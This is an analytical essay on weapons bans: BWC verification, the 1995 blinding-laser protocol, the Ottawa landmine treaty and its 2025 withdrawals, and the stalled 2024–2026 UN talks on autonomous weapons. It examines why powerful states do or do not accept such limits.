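On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged other governments to worry less about the details and use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that the United States had opposed verification for more than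 two decades, and that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance.

Progress since then has been slow. American officials held an event on the proposal in Geneva in December 2025 but left many aspects unresolved, according to CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that a working group on verification and six other topics had failed to finish its report the week before. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports some progress in August 2026 on a body to review new science, but members remained divided over controls on exports of biological technology. The group then had five negotiating days left, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. For now, the ban binds 189 countries but has no independent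 inspectors (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026).

AI might help detect weapons programmes by searching trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, without inspectors having to enter a laboratory. It would be much less useful against a programme like Biopreparat, whose buildings and purchases looked civilian, unless it had data from inside the programme.

### Low value, stigma or something stronger

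The weapons' limited usefulness is a convincing explanation for why the United States gave up its biological arsenal, but a less convincing one for chemical weapons. The Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* calls the American chemical stockpile "obsolete", but by then much of it had been waiting for destruction for decades. In 1969 Wheeler thought gas was useful for wearing down an enemy and for fighting below the nuclear level, and in the 1980s President Reagan persuaded Congress to pay for new chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, but they think it is too simple to conclude that no useful weapon can be banned.

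Stigma explains some behaviour that the weapons' low value does not. Governments usually deny using gas, and in 1969 American officials feared that keeping biological weapons would be politically damaging, even though the programme was cheap. But the Geneva Protocol had condemned both kinds of weapon since 1925, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up their largest arsenals afterwards. Stigma seems to have mattered most once officials already doubted that a weapon was worth having. It did not restrain secret programmes, which nobody could condemn until they were exposed.

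The third explanation is that powerful states could give up these weapons because they had stronger ones. Wheeler's remark about a nuclear response is direct evidence for this. The explanation also fits Crootof's finding, which Scharre and Lamberth report, that weapons are hard to ban when they are the only means of achieving a goal. A nuclear-armed state also has a selfish reason to want a ban on biological weapons, because such weapons could give a much poorer country a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. Meselson made this argument to Nixon's advisers.

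But neither superpower gave up gas simply because it had nuclear weapons. In the 1969 review, some American officials argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, but they lost the argument. Mauroni thinks both countries kept gas because it would have changed the course of a major war and each wanted to deter the other from using it. American policy changed only after the Cold War ended and the United States won the 1991 Gulf War against a country armed with chemical weapons without using any itself. That May, President George H. W. Bush promised to give up even retaliation with gas once the convention took effect. By then the United States had excellent conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

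The Soviet biological programme is a bigger problem for the substitution explanation, because the Soviet Union built the largest germ arsenal in history despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. Until he toured American sites in December 1991, Alibek believed that the United States was cheating too, so fear may explain part of the Soviet effort. North Korea and Israel also have nuclear weapons and remain outside the chemical convention. A stronger weapon makes it easier for a state to renounce a weaker one, but the state may still prefer to have both.

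A ban that depends on nuclear deterrence could also make a nuclear threat more likely in a crisis. A country without gas that wants to punish a gas attack may have to choose between conventional and nuclear weapons. DuBridge told Nixon that it would be better to go to chemical warfare than to nuclear war, and Mauroni similarly describes chemical and biological weapons as a buffer between conventional and nuclear ones.

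If the substitution explanation is even partly right, the fact that powerful states keep some weapons is not always a reason to expect them to keep others. An army with guided missiles and remotely piloted drones could give up small autonomous weapons that hunt people and still attack most of the same targets. The most capable frontier models are harder to replace, because a state that stopped at smaller models could not count on them to match a rival's superintelligence.

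Biological weapons offer a different reason for hope about those models. Nixon's advisers rated germs poorly as weapons because nobody could be sure of controlling them after release, and an AI system that its owner could not control would be a poor weapon for the same reason. But the Soviet government knew the same facts and decided that germs were worth having as weapons, and without inspectors nobody could prove for nearly twenty years that it had a weapons program.

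## Blinding lasers and landmines, two models for a ban

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to two bans from the 1990s. In 1995, before any army had fought with lasers designed to blind people, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited them. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined that ban. In 1997 a different group of states prohibited anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for decades. None of those three countries joined. The two bans suggest that powerful states will sometimes give up a weapon before it has been used, and that other states can ban a weapon without them.

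### How the laser ban came about

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong enough beam can also destroy the retina of anyone in its path. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and the few interested in them objected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of experts. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts that opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC had experts compare blindness with other battlefield injuries, partly to answer this argument.

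The CCW held a conference in 1995 to tighten its rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get lasers onto the agenda. At a preparatory meeting that January, the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on lasers. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes an American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

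The United States changed its position within eight months. In the spring, a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair and promised in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a laser, mounted on an M16 rifle, that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry to support a ban. Perry announced the new policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened.

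Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who worked on the issue, thinks the Human Rights Watch report and the letters from Congress were major reasons for the reversal. The Norinco laser may have mattered at least as much. It showed that the weapon would spread quickly, and American forces, with their expensive pilots and gunners, had a lot to lose from a cheap blinding device.

### What the protocol forbids

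The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone else. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Most of this wording came from Perry's announcement. The delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean that blinding had to be the weapon's only purpose, while the United States said blinding need only be one of several. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American meaning into the text. Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function.

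Armies may still use lasers to measure range, mark targets and destroy cameras or electronic sights, even if the lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people and powerful lasers that burn through drones are also legal. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who blinded someone accidentally would face war crimes charges, so the protocol only obliges governments to take precautions such as training. But Doswald-Beck argues that a state could not honestly call it incidental when a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them, because the laser does nothing to the binoculars.

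States are still allowed to make and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four objected that there was no time to negotiate the verification this would require. The protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for handling complaints.

Armies gave up little under this ban. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead, and the United States kept all the lasers that Perry had called "absolutely vital to our modern military". The army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser while the conference was still meeting. The protocol took effect in 1998, and 109 states had joined by April 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

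Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has worked remarkably well so far. No army has made blinding a regular way of fighting, though a breach could be hard to prove. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers pointed from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied it. Even if the complaint was accurate, a minor injury does not prove that the laser was designed to blind permanently.

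The laser ban is therefore an example of powerful states renouncing a weapon early, but it only weakly tests the pessimistic argument, which is about weapons that give a large advantage. The ban also shows that a great power can quickly drop its opposition to a ban when the weapon is marginal and rivals are about to get it too.

### A landmine treaty without the great powers

The same conference failed to agree on landmines. When its members met again in 1996, they adopted rules that still allowed some anti-personnel mines, such as those that destroyed themselves after a time or lay in fenced and marked fields. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited any government that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one outside the CCW and sign it in Ottawa by the end of 1997. Delegates finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes.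 The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines protecting South Korea, and stayed out when the other governments refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

Members of the Ottawa treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which can be extended, to clear mines from their land. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles remain legal.

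The Ottawa Convention's definition of a landmine depends on who sets off the explosion. The American Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier triggers it by hand but illegal if the victim trips a wire. A Claymore with a tripwire is arguably a very primitive autonomous weapon, since no soldier decides whom it will kill. The negotiators therefore separated weapons that a human decides to fire from weapons that go off without such a decision, even though the explosive device may be the same.

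The treaty has no permanent inspection body. Member states report on their own compliance, and campaigners check the reports. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, has published an annual survey, the Landmine Monitor, since 1999.

### Mines destroyed and people hurt

By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Clearing mines from the ground has been slower. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. Croatia declared itself free of mines in February 2026, 31 years after its war ended.

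Casualties have not fallen steadily. The table gives the Monitor's counts of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives. Figures for the first three years are rounded.

| Year | Killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 1999 | about 9,000 |
| 2013 | about 3,500 |
| 2016 | about 9,000 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

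These numbers follow wars more closely than they follow the treaty. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 545 casualties in 2022 and 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in 2025 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they had just over half of the world's casualties.

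The count also includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover, and from mines made by armed groups. These improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than factory-made anti-personnel mines did. But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines had tripled since 2020, to 1,540, so governments' own mines are part of the recent increase.

### Did countries outside the treaty change?

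Landmine production is some evidence against critics who expect a ban without the great powers to bind only states that did not want the weapon. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. ICBL-CMC now lists twelve, all outside the treaty, and thinks only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively making or developing them. China, which researchers once estimated to have 110 million mines, said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. Around 2000 the Monitor recorded new use by a dozen or so governments a year, but in most years of the 2010s it recorded no more than four.

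The treaty deserves only part of the credit. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before Ottawa, and mines become unreliable with age. There were also few wars between large armies in those years. The campaign against mines probably influenced both the treaty and the countries that stayed out of it, which makes the treaty's own effect hard to isolate.

The norm against anti-personnel mines did not hold in the harder test of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where Russia has used them extensively. At a press conference recorded in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a Monitor researcher said that Russia and Ukraine had used at least thirteen types between them, and that Russian forces had posted pictures of drones delivering four types. The Monitor also found that Iran and North Korea had recently used mines along their borders.

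The United States has not joined the mine ban treaty, but for a long time it behaved almost like a member. It used mines in the 1991 Gulf War and hardly ever afterwards. In 2014 President Obama renounced them everywhere except Korea. President Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November and December 2024 Biden's government announced two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a looser policy to replace Biden's. The stigma probably made American governments more reluctant to use mines, but they still changed the policy when they thought mines would help.

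Cluster munitions have a similar history. They are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, many of which fail to go off and then act as mines. In 2008 a group led by Norway negotiated a ban, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, outside the CCW. More than a hundred states have joined, but again not the United States, Russia or China. In 2016 the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making cluster munitions, citing the political climate and falling orders. But from 2023 the United States sent Ukraine large numbers from its old stockpile, and Russia was already using its own.

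### The withdrawals

No country had left the Ottawa treaty before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and gave the danger from it as their reason. Lebanon has since joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

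Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012. It now plans to buy a million new ones for about €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Finnish factories should start making them by 2028, but the army does not expect to have the whole order until the 2030s. The government says it will keep the mines in storage in peacetime. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland also plans to make anti-personnel mines, and that the two countries' plans cover millions of mines.

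Ukraine joined in 2006 but never finished destroying its inherited Soviet stockpile, and the Monitor has reported signs of Ukrainian mine use since 2022. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) notes that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and that military analysts thought mines could help slow the Russian advance. But a country still at war when its six-month notice period ends cannot leave until the war is over. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. ReliefWeb's *clearing the mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* describes both the suspension and Ukraine's use of mines as grave breaches.

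The rule against leaving the treaty in wartime is meant to keep the ban in force when soldiers are most tempted to break it. It also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave before a war starts.

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, on 6 March 2025. It had never owned any cluster munitions, but its government argued that it could not rule out a weapon that Russia was using and that might help defend Lithuanian territory.

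### Do bans last only until a strong neighbour threatens?

The dates when countries joined and left fit this suspicion fairly well. Finland and Poland did not become full members of the landmine treaty until 2012, when Russia seemed less dangerous, and both left after Russia invaded Ukraine. Of the five countries that withdrew from the landmine treaty, only Lithuania ever joined the cluster munitions convention, so the states most worried about a land war mostly stayed out of that ban.

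But Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the landmine treaty. The decision was easier for Norway than for Finland because Norway hosted the negotiations and its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is about 1,340 km long. Thailand and Cambodia have also remained members, although they fought each other in 2025 and Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied. Most other members do not expect an invasion, so their membership is weaker evidence of whether threatened states will stay in a ban.

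Russian minefields also did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, and officers in other countries concluded that mines were more useful than they had thought. The five governments therefore had a more threatening neighbour and a higher opinion of mines, and it is hard to say whether either change alone would have led them to leave the mine ban treaty.

The withdrawals show that a ban on a useful weapon is fragile among states that fear for their survival. They are poor evidence that the bans were worthless, because the five countries followed the rules while they were members and will need years to replace what they destroyed. They also provide little direct evidence about the most powerful states, which never joined.

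### What autonomous weapons have in common with lasers and mines

The laser protocol's narrow wording is its most useful feature to copy. Governments could ban weapons designed to hunt people without human approval, and explicitly allow the weapons that powerful states would least want to give up, such as automatic missile defence. A powerful state might even want the ban if it feared that armed groups would use cheap drones to hunt people, much as the United States had reason to fear cheap lasers.

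A rule about what a weapon is "designed" to do would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons, though. A laser's power and wavelength are good evidence of whether it can blind people, and changing them means changing the hardware. But a drone built to recognise tanks could recognise people after a software update. The timing is also worse, because the CCW's members banned blinding lasers just as they were coming onto the market. Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades, and the war in Ukraine has given armies strong reasons to want more.

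Autonomous weapons also don't cause a distinctive injury. Campaigners against blinding lasers could show soldiers blinded in the First World War, as the ICRC did on the cover of a 1994 brochure, and campaigners against landmines could show what mines did to children. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone, so the objection has to be about how the decision was made, or about mistakes the machines have not yet made in large numbers. Rosert and Sauer criticize the Stop Killer Robots campaign partly for borrowing a strategy from these earlier bans without adapting it to such differences.

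The landmine treaty offers a precedent for a rule based on whether a person triggers the weapon. It also shows that a majority can write a strict treaty quickly when no single state can block it, which is why some governments want to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW. The treaty's independent monitoring would be much harder to copy for autonomous weapons. Researchers can identify a mine from a photograph, and a mine that goes off under a farmer's foot plainly needed no soldier to trigger it. But they usually can't tell from a drone's wreck whether a person triggered its attack.

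Destroying stockpiles would also achieve less for AI weapons than for landmines. Finland has to build factories before it can have mines again, but a country that had deleted the targeting software from its drones could reinstall a saved copy almost immediately. The Ottawa treaty reduced the number of mine producers, but a similar treaty would have trouble doing this for small autonomous drones, because their motors, cameras and processors come from civilian suppliers. For frontier models, a treaty without the United States and China, which both stayed out of Ottawa, would be of almost no use, since they train nearly all of them.

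Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, which have just returned to landmines, may be the hardest countries to bring into a treaty on autonomous weapons. They face a larger army, and autonomous drones, like minefields, could help them hold it off with few soldiers. The treaty might therefore lack some of the smaller democracies that supported the landmine ban when they felt safer, as well as the strongest states.

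## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly pursued it through the CCW, the forum that banned blinding lasers in 1995. The CCW is a framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, and each member chooses which protocols to join. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a protocol could in principle cover the armies most likely to use the weapons. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

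### Twelve years of preparation

The members held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*) and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. An attempt to start treaty negotiations failed in 2021. In 2023 the members settled on a more cautious mandate, asking the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code, so states could discuss what an agreement might contain without accepting that there would be a treaty.

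The experts spent 30 days discussing autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft known as the rolling text, and more and more states wanted to turn it into law. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) declared on behalf of more than forty states that they were ready to negotiate from the draft. By August 2026 more than seventy states were ready to do so, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which also reports that 130 countries favour some kind of binding rules.

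### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first would ban certain autonomous weapons, and the second would restrict how armies use the rest.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft on what the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), covered any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This included weapons that only damaged objects and weapons for which a person had set the target's parameters in advance. A drone sent to find and attack tanks in a particular valley would therefore be an autonomous weapon, because the drone would choose which tank to attack.

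The upper tier prohibited the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with the laws of war. It also prohibited weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft listed ways to achieve it. Armies would limit the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks. A weapon could not significantly change its own mission without a human, and its users would need a way to deactivate it in time. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles could probably meet these conditions, but a drone that roams a city for a week looking for anyone with a rifle probably could not.

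A government could accept most of the prohibitions in the upper tier without giving anything up, because a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already illegal to use. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots also want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would be a real sacrifice for some armies. The draft never contained that prohibition.

The draft lost most from its lower tier, which would have given armies new instructions, in the experts' last session, which ended on 4 September 2026. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reports that both countries proposed late changes and deletions to a text that most of the others supported. The United States also formally approached at least six governments to win them over. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026)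 relays a Washington Post investigation that reached the same conclusion from documents and three people familiar with the talks.

The experts adopted a report by consensus. A week later, delegates discussed what they had given up to reach agreement, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland regretted the loss of the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable, and the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons. Norway regretted the loss of the rule that a human must authorise important changes to a mission. The report also left out the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects, although Brazil pointed out that existing law already implies it.

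What remained was still more than the group had agreed before. The American delegate was pleased that it finally had a characterisation of autonomous weapons, something that had "long eluded us". Anderson and Waxman had thought agreement on what to prohibit unattainable, and a shared description of the weapon is about half of such an agreement.

Delegates agreed less about human control. They praised the report for requiring "control and human judgment". During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to modify both nouns, since otherwise the control need not be human. Italy understood the report to mean that people could exercise both "directly or indirectly". In a statement that the United Nations also transcribed, Turkey said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A commander who approves a mission might satisfy that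 reading even if the drone finds its target hours later. The phrase probably survived because states with quite different views of human control could all accept it.

### The last night in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference, where the members had to decide what to do with the experts' report, was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026, but a dispute over observers nearly stopped it from starting. The European Union attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes how Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that any state be able to stop them if they became political. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting their agendas. Stanciuc reports that Russia objected to the agenda again on the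 Monday, and the other members went ahead with informal talks to get round its veto.

The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year. A clear majority supported the 2028 version early in the week, but later drafts scaled it back. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but others in the room could fairly easily dispute the sequence of drafts if it were wrong, and the final wording matches other reports.

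| Time | What the draft mandate asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the operative parts in square brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; later, an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol; later still, one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
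| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The chair announced a deal at about 4:30.

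Losing the word "protocol" may have hurt the supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which the press concentrated on. In 2019 the UN General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and the result was a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention. The supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty had already given up "protocol" before 2:00, so they had no assurance that they were working on a treaty. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was the only remaining reference to the two tiers.

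The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, it will draft provisions and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision will need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty in 2028 as they did in 2026.

The states that wanted more also had a veto and could have refused this mandate. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, talks of a glass half full or half empty, while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn says states are "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

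### Russia and the United States

Russia told the September meeting that it had heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and states should decide for themselves how to keep control of them. Like Anderson and Waxman, it also thinks the weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

Existing laws apply to autonomous weapons, but they leave much open. For example, whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is nearby at the time, yet the law does not specify how long a machine may keep searching after a person last looked at the area. The limits on time and area in the December draft would have helped to answer this. If autonomous weapons can be safer than soldiers, that is an argument for requiring reliability, which was one of the requirements removed from the draft.

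The American delegate said in September that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. The delegate said this work would almost certainly take several years and might need subgroups of lawyers and engineers. Meanwhile, states could voluntarily tell each other how they keep their weapons within the law. In November the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

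Some of this is reasonable, because a rule about machine learning written in 2014 would have been out of date long ago. But the United States and Russia had just removed several of the provisions that the United States now said needed more work, including the rule on reviewing modified weapons.

It is hard to say how far the United States would have gone in resisting negotiations on its own, because once Russia had refused to negotiate, the United States did not need to refuse. Accounts of the final hours mostly describe Russian objections, though Løvold blames both countries.

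### What the United States is protecting

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on these weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including certain human-supervised defences that protect ships or bases from attacks too fast for people to handle.

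Both the directive and the lower tier of the UN draft rely on human judgment, testing and training, and neither requires a human decision for every shot. So the United States would probably have to give up few existing weapons under rules like those in the draft, but it could no longer change the rules by itself. The Pentagon can now revise the directive whenever it likes and decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon. A treaty would give other governments a standard by which to judge those decisions.

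Congress could also pass laws that tighten or loosen the limits on the Pentagon, and a Senate committee addressed the subject in a bill in June 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon planned to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2027, although Stanciuc writes that it did so in October 2026. It is unclear from the name how many decisions the command's weapons will make for themselves, but the command will have its own budget and generals, who are unlikely to recommend giving the weapons up.

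### China's narrow ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which seems to make it an exception among the powerful states. In September 2026, however, its delegate said only that China supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

China's position depends on an unusual definition. In a 2018 paper, China described the weapons it wanted to ban as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all these characteristics. A drone that hunts people but that its operator can recall would arguably fall outside the definition.

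In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. But Esper was trying to persuade other countries to distrust Chinese technology, and advertising does not prove what a drone can do. If he was right, China was proposing a ban while its companies sold weapons that most people would expect the ban to cover. China may still have been consistent by its own definition of the weapons to be banned. Its support for a ban is therefore weak evidence that it would give up a weapon it wanted.

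### India, Israel and the divided Europeans

India wants the experts to keep deliberating and to exchange examples of good practice, and it opposes any second set of talks outside the CCW. It worries that rules would stigmatise a new technology and hold back legitimate research. It also reminded the September meeting that states live in "different security realities". The phrase reflects a real concern, since India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

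Israel said less, praising the CCW as the right forum and stressing that the experts' report did not settle whether any future agreement would be binding. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the big arms producers that oppose binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted such rules.

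European states want different things from the talks. Austria and Ireland told the September meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would be pointless, and Norway agreed. France was open to negotiations but wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. Germany asked for an "international instrument", which avoids the question of whether it would be binding. Britain emphasised keeping the consensus the experts had reached.

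Singapore's delegate defended the cautious states' position by saying that a binding treaty may be the gold standard, but not if it is premature. The delegate said a treaty could "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. South Korea also argued for bringing in all the major states.

Campaigners reply that the cautious states have had enough time. In September, the ICRC's delegate stressed to the meeting that the old mandate was over, calling it "consummated, executed, and discharged". The ICRC wanted states to negotiate a treaty in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year limit, and cared more about starting than about which forum states used.

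### Votes and declarations that nobody can veto

The General Assembly decides by majority, and its votes show that the opponents are isolated. In November 2023, 164 states in its disarmament committee supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and five, including Russia and India, opposed it. Later resolutions received 156 votes in 2025 and 163 in October 2026.

These totals overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A government could vote for that without wanting to negotiate soon, or without wanting a binding result. At the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of the difference comes from states that vote in the General Assembly but do not belong to the CCW.

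The American vote is more informative. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. It made a similar change at a series of international summits on the military use of AI, which produce voluntary declarations. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged risk assessments and thorough testing. Neither the United States nor China signed.

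### Was it the states or the forum?

One reading of the November conference is that powerful states will never accept limits on a weapon they expect to be useful. The other is that the consensus rule let a few governments block everyone else, and that a better forum would have produced a treaty.

The forum has many problems. The 2025 annual meeting of the CCW's members lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to *CCW Report*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. In November 2026 Russia held up work on autonomous weapons over a quarrel about the European Union's speaking time. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. (It did agree a protocol in 2003, but that covers clearing up unexploded munitions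 after a war.) Any one of the 128 member states can block the rest, which is bound to produce weak results when members disagree.

The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it prevents a ban only when a member chooses to block it. The CCW banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. The United States had opposed that ban too, but dropped its opposition within eight months because the weapon was marginal and likely to spread.

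The A Coruña declaration is even stronger evidence that the forum is not to blame. No state had a veto there and the declaration was voluntary, but the United States still did not sign it, so its objection in Geneva was not only to binding law. China did not sign either, which is a reason not to take its support for a ban at face value.

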